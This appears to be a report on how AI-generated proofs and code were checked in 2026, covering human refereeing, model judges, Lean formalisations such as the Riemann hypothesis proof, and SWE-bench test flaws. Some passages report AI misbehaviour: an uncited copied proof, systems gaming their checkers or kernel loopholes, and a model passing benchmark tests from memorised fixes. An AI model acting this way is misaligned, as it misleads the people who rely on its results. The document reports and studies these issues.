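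Correct solutions could be tiring to read as well. A referee who judged one essentially flawless still found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line", because its technical arguments were interleaved and unmotivated. None of the solutions to the two most visual problems included a figure. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a recent proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. One followed his paper line by line in places, including the labels, and never cited it. The organisers wrote that they would have called this plagiarism in a human submission.

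### Negative scores for wrong proofs

In the third batch, in October 2026, a wrong proof could cost a system points. Referees scored correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, and a blank submission or an openly partial result received zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) observes that this makes the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation. If a correct proof earned exactly 1 and a wrong one −1, a system that was right with probability p would gain on average

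p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

by submitting. It should therefore submit only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

One system, Anthropic's Siege harness, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, submitted nothing for five of the ten problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Three of its other five solutions scored at least 0.5, the threshold for counting as correct. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra submitted solutions to all ten, and seven met the threshold. Siege therefore gave the referees fewer wrong proofs to read, two against three, but its proofs were no more likely to be right. With so few problems, the difference between three in five and seven in ten means little.

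ProofCouncil, which now used GPT-6 Astra among other models, gave passing answers to nine problems, and a harness called MerLean did so for four. Humanize, the first entrant to use an open-weight model, gave none. First Proof (2026) reported that every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. These headline figures count only passes, so declining to answer does not raise a system's count.

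GPT-6 Astra's run cost $36, less than a third of the cost of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's run in June, and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the scoring changed. Refereeing still took 30 experts and a two-day meeting, for 45 submissions. Exposition was still weak, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for it. Citations had improved substantially since June, but the referees found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

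### Model judges in place of referees

Few developers can assemble 30 referees. The team behind Ansatz, another harness, tested it on the third-batch problems and used a language model to grade the results against the published answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure* calls these grades comparisons of statements, not reviews of proofs. A judge that could review the proofs would remove most of the checking work described above. Most measurements of such judges use competition or university-level proofs, because those are the ones that people have graded in large numbers.

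Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models as judges of olympiad proofs that experts had marked. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of how often a judge accepts a correct proof and how often it rejects a flawed one. It ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also had each model judge the same proof three times, and the small models were up to 25% less likely than the large ones to give the same verdict each time.

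The wording of the instructions mattered more than the choice of model. One prompt, which demanded strict step-by-step checking, made the judges reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. With more lenient prompts, judges typically missed errors either by repeating the flawed reasoning and approving it, or by silently supplying a missing argument and giving the proof credit for it. The second failure is a particular problem for proofs that gloss over the hard step, and it becomes more serious when developers use a judge's verdicts as rewards in training. Naik and colleagues found that a panel of varied prompts helped. When they called Qwen3.5-35B 12 times per proof and required eight approvals, its balanced accuracy on one dataset rose from 75.5% to 85.2%.

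Partial credit is harder to judge than pass or fail. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions and matched each error to a deduction in the marking scheme. Two human graders scored the solutions out of seven and came within one point of each other on 85% of them. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the human grades as closely as the humans agreed with each other.

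AI judges also tend to be generous. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of them with experts who had spent over 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 university-level proofs. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 marked up to 0.18 too high on average, and Llama 4 Maverick up to 0.36. Llama passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. These are older models, and newer ones may be stricter.

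Users can make a panel of judges stricter by requiring them all to agree. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three cheap open models grade 1,000 olympiad proofs, of which human graders had passed 341. Precision is the share of proofs accepted by the panel that the humans had also passed, and recall is the share of proofs the humans had passed that the panel accepted. The last two columns follow from Grayzel's rates.

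| Rule | Precision | Recall | Bad proofs accepted, of 659 | Good proofs rejected, of 341 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three judges must pass the proof | 0.744 | 0.912 | 107 | 30 |
| All three must pass it | 0.855 | 0.777 | 45 | 76 |

Requiring all three judges to accept a proof removes more than half of the false acceptances but more than doubles the false rejections. Even then, the human graders failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs. This method costs little, since the cheapest of the three judges cost $0.0016 per proof. Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 100 times as much and agreed with the human verdicts no more often on a sample of 200.

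On research problems, where correct proofs are rarer, a larger share of the proofs this panel accepted would be wrong. If it graded 700 answers of which 63 were correct, as in the Aletheia study, and made errors at the same rates, it would accept about 49 correct answers and 43 wrong ones under the unanimous rule. This estimate is probably optimistic, because Grayzel's judges had a reference solution to compare each proof with. Grayzel makes no claim about judging without one.

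ProofCouncil's run in June gives some evidence about how well models judge proofs without a reference proof. In this harness, one model writes a proof while another, the critic, looks for errors. A fresh copy of the critic, which has not seen the earlier drafts, must then approve the final version. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger et al., 2026) compares the critics' verdicts with the referees'. On one problem, the original critic accepted an incomplete proof seven times, and a fresh critic rejected it each time. But on another problem, the critic rejected every version of a proof that the referees passed. It also approved the matroid solution with the false citations. Schmitt and colleagues later showed that solution to GPT-5.5 Pro, which identified part of the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. After seeing the human proof, it asked for major revisions.

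Schmitt and colleagues also ran ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from researchers, 21 of whom sent back comments. None reported a false proof among the outputs that claimed to solve the stated problem, which is a much better record than Aletheia's. Five outputs were complete solutions. Two others solved an easier problem than the researcher meant, and the critic is unlikely to catch such a mistake because it interprets the question the same way as the author model.

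## Research mathematics in 2026: the return to machine-checked proofs

While First Proof's referees were reading prose proofs, the companies with the strongest systems returned to delivering formal proofs. OpenAI published a counterexample in prose in May 2026, ten results with Lean proofs in August, and hundreds of manuscripts in October, fewer than half of them with Lean code. In November a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that existed only in Lean. These releases left human readers with very different amounts of work, which depended less on the length of the proofs than on how the formal statements were written.

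### May: a counterexample in prose

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid has many such pairs, and most mathematicians expected that no arrangement could do much better. The maximum would then be n^(1+o(1)), which grows more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above 0. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had found an infinite family of arrangements that beat this bound by a polynomial factor. The points come from a number system much richer than the integers, in which many differences between points have absolute value exactly 1.

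The proof was in prose. On the same day, Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt, Will Sawin and several colleagues posted a shorter version that they had checked themselves, and traced its main ideas to existing work in number theory. Kallel and El Louadi recount that Sawin later supplied an explicit constant and that Gowers indicated he would recommend the result for the *Annals of Mathematics*. Other mathematicians soon built on the result, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five papers that had followed by August, including one that disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

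On 26 June, five weeks after the announcement, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI reported that he had steered ChatGPT to a complete formal proof in Lean that assumed only the usual axioms. The work required formalising global class field theory, a part of number theory from the early twentieth century that still has no short proofs. Kevin Buzzard had run a summer school on formalising class field theory in 2025, when the global case "seemed like a fantasy" (quoted on skybrian-links.exe.xyz).

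Checking the argument in Lean resolved little doubt, because specialists had already read and accepted it. But the episode weakened one objection to formal proofs, which was that too little of the research literature existed in Lean. Google DeepMind's team had judged Aletheia's Erdős solutions in prose partly for that reason. A few months later, a model directed by one person could write the missing theory in Lean.

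### August: ten results with Lean proofs

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results, most on problems open for decades. They include new bounds on sphere packing, the first non-sofic groups (groups that finite permutations cannot approximate), and a hardness result for the closest vector problem, which matters for post-quantum cryptography. An internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model, found the arguments, using tokens that would have cost roughly $2,000. Staff used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and it then formalised each argument in Lean, so it worked in prose and delivered a formal proof, as the LEAP framework did on olympiad problems.

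Kallel and El Louadi measured how much of this code a person would have to read. OpenAI had put the statements of the theorems in separate files from the proofs, so the comparison is simple:

21,581,745 bytes of proofs ÷ 56,901 bytes of statements ≈ 379

The statements therefore make up about 0.25% of the code. The statement of the result on Connes's conjecture is 223 lines long, which Kallel and El Louadi call an afternoon's work for the right reader.

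But few people are well placed to check the statements. The statement files contain 38 theorem statements and 218 local definitions, although every file imports Mathlib. Readers can rely on Mathlib's reviewers for definitions taken from the library, but they have to compare each local definition with the standard meaning themselves. The file on spherical codes has 60 local definitions, and the one on the closest vector problem has 40, including definitions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. The files on non-sofic groups and on Ramsey numbers have only three each.

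Careful human teams also misstate theorems. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. In 2017 a reader noticed that c could depend on the packing, whereas the intended statement has one constant for all packings. The two versions differ only in the order of two quantifiers, and the kernel would accept a valid proof of either.

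OpenAI labels the August development "agent-reviewed" in its records, which suggests that another AI system, not a human specialist, compared the statements with the problems. Kallel and El Louadi credit the company for disclosing this and acknowledge that people may have read the statements without recording it.

The release also came a week after Ramana Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture exposed a bug in Lean's kernel. According to skybrian-links.exe.xyz's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar published the code on 25 July, and on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which any other statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix within about an hour of the report. Such bugs are more dangerous with AI-generated proofs, because a system trained against a kernel may find a loophole, and nobody is likely to spot it among thousands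 of lines. OpenAI's repository included settings for checking its proofs with a second, independent kernel.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the ten results led to a public argument that Lean could not settle. The result concerns groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. Mathematicians can use a group G to build a larger object, the group von Neumann algebra L(G), and different groups sometimes give the same algebra. For example, the cyclic group with four elements and the symmetry group of a rectangle both give the algebra of lists of four complex numbers. The groups differ because only the cyclic group has an element that must be repeated four times to get back to the identity.

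Around 1980 Alain Connes conjectured that this cannot happen if the group meets two conditions. It must be ICC, which means that it is infinite and every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. It must also have Kazhdan's property (T): whenever the group acts on a Hilbert space in such a way that some unit vectors hardly move, some nonzero vector does not move at all. Weisstein, in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, writes the conjecture as

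L(G) = L(H) ⇒ G = H

where "=" means that the two objects have the same structure.

OpenAI's counterexample exploits the same loss of information as the small example above. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, describes the mechanism:

1. Each group combines an abelian group D with another group H that acts on it.
2. The algebra of the combined group depends only on how H moves the points of a probability space associated with D. It does not record how the elements of D add up.
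3. OpenAI kept H fixed and chose two versions of D whose probability spaces H moves in the same way, so the two algebras agree.
4. In one version, adding any element to itself gives zero. The other version has elements of order four.
5. H has no elements of finite order apart from the identity. Only one of the combined groups therefore has an element of order four, and the two groups cannot be the same.

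The proof must also show that both groups are ICC and have property (T). Within a day of the release, J. L. Nielsen posted a paper arguing that one of them has neither property. 梦晨 (2026) reports in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！* that Nielsen traced the 37,000 lines of Lean code and found that the lemmas about conjugacy classes concern objects obtained by a dual transformation, so they might miss some elements of the actual group. Nielsen also formalised the objections. According to the abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) was still sharing on Mathstodon in mid-September, the formalisation compiles with no errors or gaps.

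Lean had thus accepted code from both sides. The two developments do not necessarily contradict each other, because they may be about different groups, and a kernel cannot check whether the group in Nielsen's file is the one OpenAI meant.

A simpler reason Nielsen's point about the lemmas was weak is that the theorem states only that groups with certain properties exist. If the kernel is sound and the definitions are right, such groups exist, regardless of which lemmas the proof used and whether the manuscript describes the same groups. Kallel and El Louadi note that OpenAI's formal statement includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. For a theorem that only asserts existence, reading the statement and its definitions should be enough to settle this kind of objection, though Kallel and El Louadi think nobody can settle it by reading the statement alone.

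One definition needed an expert's attention. Lean sorts mathematical objects into levels called universes to avoid paradoxes, and OpenAI's definition of property (T) covers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group. Kallel and El Louadi flag this restriction but don't call it an error. It is probably harmless, because testing fairly small Hilbert spaces is enough for a countable group, and every universe contains copies of those.

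The argument was still going on at the end of August. An OpenAI mathematician had publicly rebutted the critique, and commentators had found an apparent mistake in its group theory. The critique also looked machine-generated, and other people were investigating Nielsen's institution, which seemed to exist only as a website. Some participants had asked language models which side was right. Kallel and El Louadi found no public record of a specialist who had read the 223 lines and explained what they meant.

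The conjecture is now known to be false. By 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement, Zhou had drafted a different counterexample, mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol. In Zhou's version, D and H stay the same and only the action of H on D changes. The paper is in prose, though Zhou checked selected parts in Lean and takes responsibility for the whole. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, which Anthropic hosts, is also in prose. It gives another pair of groups, built from integer vectors with four entries and 4 × 4 integer matrices.

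Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as ICC with property (T), and Weisstein credits OpenAI with the disproof. Neither was auditing the Lean definitions, but Nielsen's conclusion that the conjecture "remains open" no longer has any support. Readable proofs did more to resolve the matter than OpenAI's Lean code, even though the code was available from the first day.

Kallel and El Louadi contrast this dispute with the quick acceptance of the unit distance result, and argue that machine checking shifts the burden onto scarce experts. The rest of the August release fits this contrast less well. Weisstein's *Soficity Conjecture* cites a paper on non-sofic groups that Kun and Thom posted on 20 August, less than three weeks after OpenAI's, and another by Sandhu and Thom in October. The Lean statement of that result was the shortest of the ten and had only three local definitions. This may have helped,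 but specialists may equally have found the topic more attractive.

### October: 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The models spent an average of three hours on each result. Nearly all the results came from a simple prompt, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI.

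A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on its construction. None of the three had Lean code. A reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long calculation, but a formal proof containing one should not compile.

Most of the other manuscripts also lacked this protection. On Xena, Buzzard estimates that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. He also counts 290 theorems with Lean code, which would be 40% of the papers if each theorem came from a different one.

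The Lean code did not always check a paper's main result. For about 38 of the 290 theorems, it does not even state that result. Paper 194, for example, proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, without restrictions on dimension or characteristic, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4. Buzzard thinks the corollary is impressive in its own right, and he stresses that OpenAI never said the code covered everything. He has the impression that the company published before finishing some of the formalisations.

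Even when the formal theorem is the right one, the Lean proof may follow a different argument from the paper. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Bastounis and colleagues found this in OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The theorem is still true, but anyone who studies the manuscript to learn why is reading an argument that no proof checker has verified.

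The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a broader objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he considers this an appeal to authority, and says he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's idea that a deductive proof is a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who must be compelled to agree. Lean mechanises the sceptic's part, but Friedman considers it a poor substitute for human scepticism, which also trains the sceptic's intuition.

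Friedman is right about what a mathematician learns by questioning a proof, but mathematicians have never been able to question the proof of every theorem they use. They have usually trusted a referee instead. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) cites the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson's opinion that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. A kernel is a better authority on whether a proof is valid than refereeing as it is practiced.

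### Buzzard's four questions

After the October release, people disagreed about how much the phrase "checked in Lean" should count for. Some thought it guaranteed that a paper was correct. Others pointed to the July bug and to the tendency of AI systems to game their checkers. In a post of 12 November, Buzzard proposed four questions to ask about any Lean repository, particularly an AI-generated one:

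1. Does the formal statement match the informal theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof depend on a bug in the kernel?

Computers can answer all of these questions except the one about the informal theorem, which a person has to answer. Compiling still takes some care, because AI-generated code could in theory delete the user's files. Buzzard put the code in a sandbox for this reason when Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

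Code that compiles may still not prove the intended theorem. A file somewhere in a large repository might change a key definition so that a theorem with the right name becomes trivially true. The tool comparator checks for this kind of substitution, and in its "paranoid" mode it also runs the proof through several kernels.

Nobody had yet run all these tests systematically on OpenAI's October results, though Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures.

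### November: the Riemann hypothesis without a paper

Eight days after Buzzard's post, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for a complex number s with real part above 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to all other complex numbers except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge's proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of similar functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

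Alpöge published only a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. The note does not contain the proof. Claude's attempts at a readable version had run to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge thought it would be inappropriate to post an enormous unreadable document. He also admitted that he had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that, unlike most of OpenAI's October results, this one came from repeated attempts in which an expert's judgement played a major part.

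The checks took about a day. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof by going through Buzzard's questions:

| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people built it and obtained the same exported proof file |
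| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical |
| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof |

The checkers ran on an inert export, so malicious code in the source files could not have affected them. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided set theory is consistent. July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had needed a separate bug in each of two programs, while a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to get past many more programs.

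Number theorists also ran the checks themselves. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who edits a number theory journal, compiled the archive and published his logs. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled on the University of Waterloo's servers, that the final theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that the kernel nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 declarations behind them. The communities' certificate covers Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. For the generalised version, Rubinstein explained why the Lean statements express the hypothesis correctly.

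People had written and reviewed the formal statement before anyone had a proof, so they did not have to argue about it, unlike with OpenAI's result on Connes's conjecture. Alpöge could not have adjusted the statement to suit his argument, and readers did not need to learn a private vocabulary. There was also no prose proof that could disagree with the Lean proof.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof, written without AI, of the generalised hypothesis. Torres notes that Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had contacted him about problems they had found with the help of AI models. Conrad had not reached a verdict on the prose proof after months of reading, whereas experts had certified 17 million lines of Lean in about a day.

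Formalising an argument in Lean can also reveal gaps that its author missed. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had submitted a long paper to a number theory journal, arguing that no 3 × 3 magic square has nine different positive square numbers as its entries. The reviewer suggested formalising the argument in Lean rather than looking for an error, since few number theorists would agree to search a long paper for one. Fukui had never used Lean and relied on AI coding agents. To formalise the last step, Fukui had to state separately a condition that the manuscript had passed over, which revealed that the manuscript contained no proof of it.

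### Shorter and more readable versions

Alpöge predicted that others would soon simplify the proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version that proves the same theorems. Its compact edition has 112,827 lines, about 76,000 of them code, and is roughly 150 times shorter than the original. A second edition, meant to be easier to read, has about 300,000 lines. By the next day, Rubinstein had run the compact edition through comparator's paranoid mode. The run took five hours, and all six kernels accepted the proof.

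Researchers could shorten the proof this quickly because they had a checker. Condensing a long prose proof risks dropping a necessary step, so someone has to reread the result. Here the kernels could confirm that the shorter version still proved the same statements, even though nobody had yet fully understood the original.

A readable account is taking longer. With Claude, Codex and Gemini, Rubinstein produced a 164-page guide by 21 November and a 265-page version the following day. It covers only the zeta function and is meant to follow the style of classical number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one central inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, together with two further estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On its own, this would be a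 conditional result, but Lean has verified the full theorem, so readers can treat the guide as a partial account of a proof they already know to be correct.

Fukui mentions another commentary, in which AI agents go through the compact edition unit by unit, but no human has refereed it yet.

Terence Tao ranks AI-assisted results by how well people have "digested" them. Torres recounts that Tao compared three on the day of Alpöge's release. The best digested was a human-readable proof that solutions of the Euler equations for fluids can blow up. A proof of the same for the Navier–Stokes equations was readable but incomplete, and the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, was the least digested. At first sight, it seemed to Tao to draw on much of the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry, large areas of modern number theory. Mathematicians still have to work out which of those tools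 the proof needs, which ideas are new, and what else they can prove with them.

### Fermat and the finite simple groups

Two other large formal proofs of 2026 concern theorems that mathematicians already accepted. Claude wrote one, the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, largely on its own. Mathematicians had little doubt about the theorem because specialists had examined Andrew Wiles's proof closely in the 1990s. A referee's questions exposed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired a year later.

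The classification of the finite simple groups had never received that kind of scrutiny. It lists the finite groups that cannot be broken down into smaller ones, including 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no infinite family. About a hundred authors wrote the proof across hundreds of articles, and Fukui writes that no referee ever read all of it. Mathematicians declared it complete in 1983, but one case remained open until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled it in more than 1,200 pages. Shortly before Buzzard's November post on Xena, Axiom announced a formally verified proof of the classification.

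The statement of this theorem is much harder to check than Fermat's, because it has to define every group on the list. Its file imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that matter to the statement. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib, and Buzzard had met nobody who had carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of them.

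| Formal proof | Size of the Lean code | What a reader must check in the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ten results, August | 20.6 megabytes | 55.6 kilobytes, with 218 local definitions |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Over 13 million lines | A line or two about whole numbers |
| Finite simple groups | Over 250,000 lines imported by the statement's file | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17.4 million lines, later 112,827 | A statement already in Mathlib |

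Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. If someone had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, so that the real group was missing from the list, the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But the proof does not rule out a faulty definition that also admits groups that do not belong, because the theorem would then still be true, and easier to prove. A specialist therefore still needs to read the 5,600 lines, looking above all for definitions that are too broad.

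### December: exotic four-dimensional spheres

In December OpenAI again released manuscripts with Lean code that covers only part of them. The six papers, dated 4 December, concern the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture is that every space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure, so a single counterexample is enough to refute it. A smooth structure determines which functions on a space count as smooth.

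According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), a public build report records that Lean accepted a proof of one such exception. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many, but Lean has not checked that part, so topologists will have to read it.

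## Software: from passing tests to being accepted by maintainers

In software, the output and the checker have stayed much the same as models have improved. A coding model writes a program or changes an existing one, and a test suite runs it. The best models now pass the tests for about 80% of the problems on the best-known benchmarks, but maintainers would reject many of the changes that pass.

### How tests score code

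A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It covers only the inputs somebody thought of, whereas a proof of correctness covers them all. OpenAI's HumanEval (2021) uses tests to score models on 164 short Python functions. The model receives each function's name and a description of what it should do, and writes the rest.

A model's answers vary between attempts, so researchers report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it for one problem, they generate n attempts, count the c attempts that pass, and compute

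pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts fail. If 3 of 10 attempts pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. A high pass@5 is useful mainly to someone who has the tests, because anyone else has to work out which of the five attempts to keep.

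SWE-bench (2023) replaced short functions with changes to real software. Each problem starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and returns a patch, a set of changes to the files. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the patch must pass two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other already passes on the old code and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything those tests cover.

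Some of the original problems were impossible to solve as described. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original problems, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500. Those 500 problems, called SWE-bench Verified, became the standard measure of coding ability.

### Eighteen issues and no mergeable patch

Contributors to an open-source project submit patches as pull requests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge them. In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with this kind of review. Its *Research Update* covers 18 issues from two large repositories, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. Human developers had spent 20 minutes to four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours.

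The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with basic tools for editing files and running commands. It could not see the tests that the human developers had written for their own fixes, so it could not tailor its code to them. METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the human solution on GitHub. In the remaining runs, it passed all the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

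METR's researchers then read 15 of the patches and judged whether a maintainer could merge them without substantial extra work. None was ready.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
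| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Apart from core functionality, patches that passed had roughly the same problems as patches that failed. The sample is so small that each passing patch accounts for 25 percentage points in the last column. Still, all 15 patches had at least three of the five problems, so a slightly more lenient reviewer probably wouldn't have merged many of them.

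Most of the problems were easy to fix. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took. These are rough guesses by METR's staff, who did not maintain either project. Both repositories have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, and METR had put little effort into improving the agent's performance.

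### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026 METR published a larger study that used real maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. Five models wrote the patches, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

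Maintainers are not consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68%. METR treated that rate as the best achievable score and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

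Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere in the project or did not resolve the issue. METR had asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the most common fault in its first study, so a normal review would probably have been harsher.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Human contributors can normally revise their code after feedback, but each model had only one attempt. The human patches in the baseline had already been reviewed and merged, so the study compares first drafts with finished work. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request. METR thought better prompting could fix many of the remaining faults.

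### Tests that accept bad code and reject good code

Patches that pass the tests without resolving the issue are false positives of the test suite. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-ABS* that developers write tests to confirm their own patch, not to separate every right patch from every wrong one. One of their examples is an issue in the web framework Django, which has to pass a database password to another program as a string of text. The official fix converts the password to a string first. The benchmark only tests passwords that are already strings, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, though all of them would fail on a password stored as a number.

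Yu and colleagues used language models to strengthen the tests in two stages:

1. They found the lines of code that a fix affects and added tests for those that the existing tests never ran.
2. They had a model write patches that were subtly wrong but passed the existing tests, then write new tests to reject them. If a test also rejected a correct alternative, the model loosened it.

The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, or about one in five. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

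The one-in-five figure is probably too high, because the new tests are based on the official fix and can check for behaviour the issue never mentions. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*) rechecked 60 Django patches that the stronger tests had rejected and judged eight of them correct. They also reclassified three of 30 accepted patches as wrong. Of the 55 patches they counted as wrong in total, 32 failed a test for behaviour that the issue may not require.

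The benchmark's original tests have the same fault. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require specific implementation details. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the problem description omits. For example, the official patch for one SymPy problem fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.

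OpenAI selected these problems because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems make up about 82 of the 500, or 16%. If nobody could solve them from the description alone, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. METR's maintainers had found much less evidence of unfair tests. They looked at failed patches for 27 issues and would have merged a rejected patch for only one. But that check was small, and a patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad.

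Models could also pass unfair tests if they had seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not specify. In its reasoning, the model noted that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some official fixes from memory. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, because improvements increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

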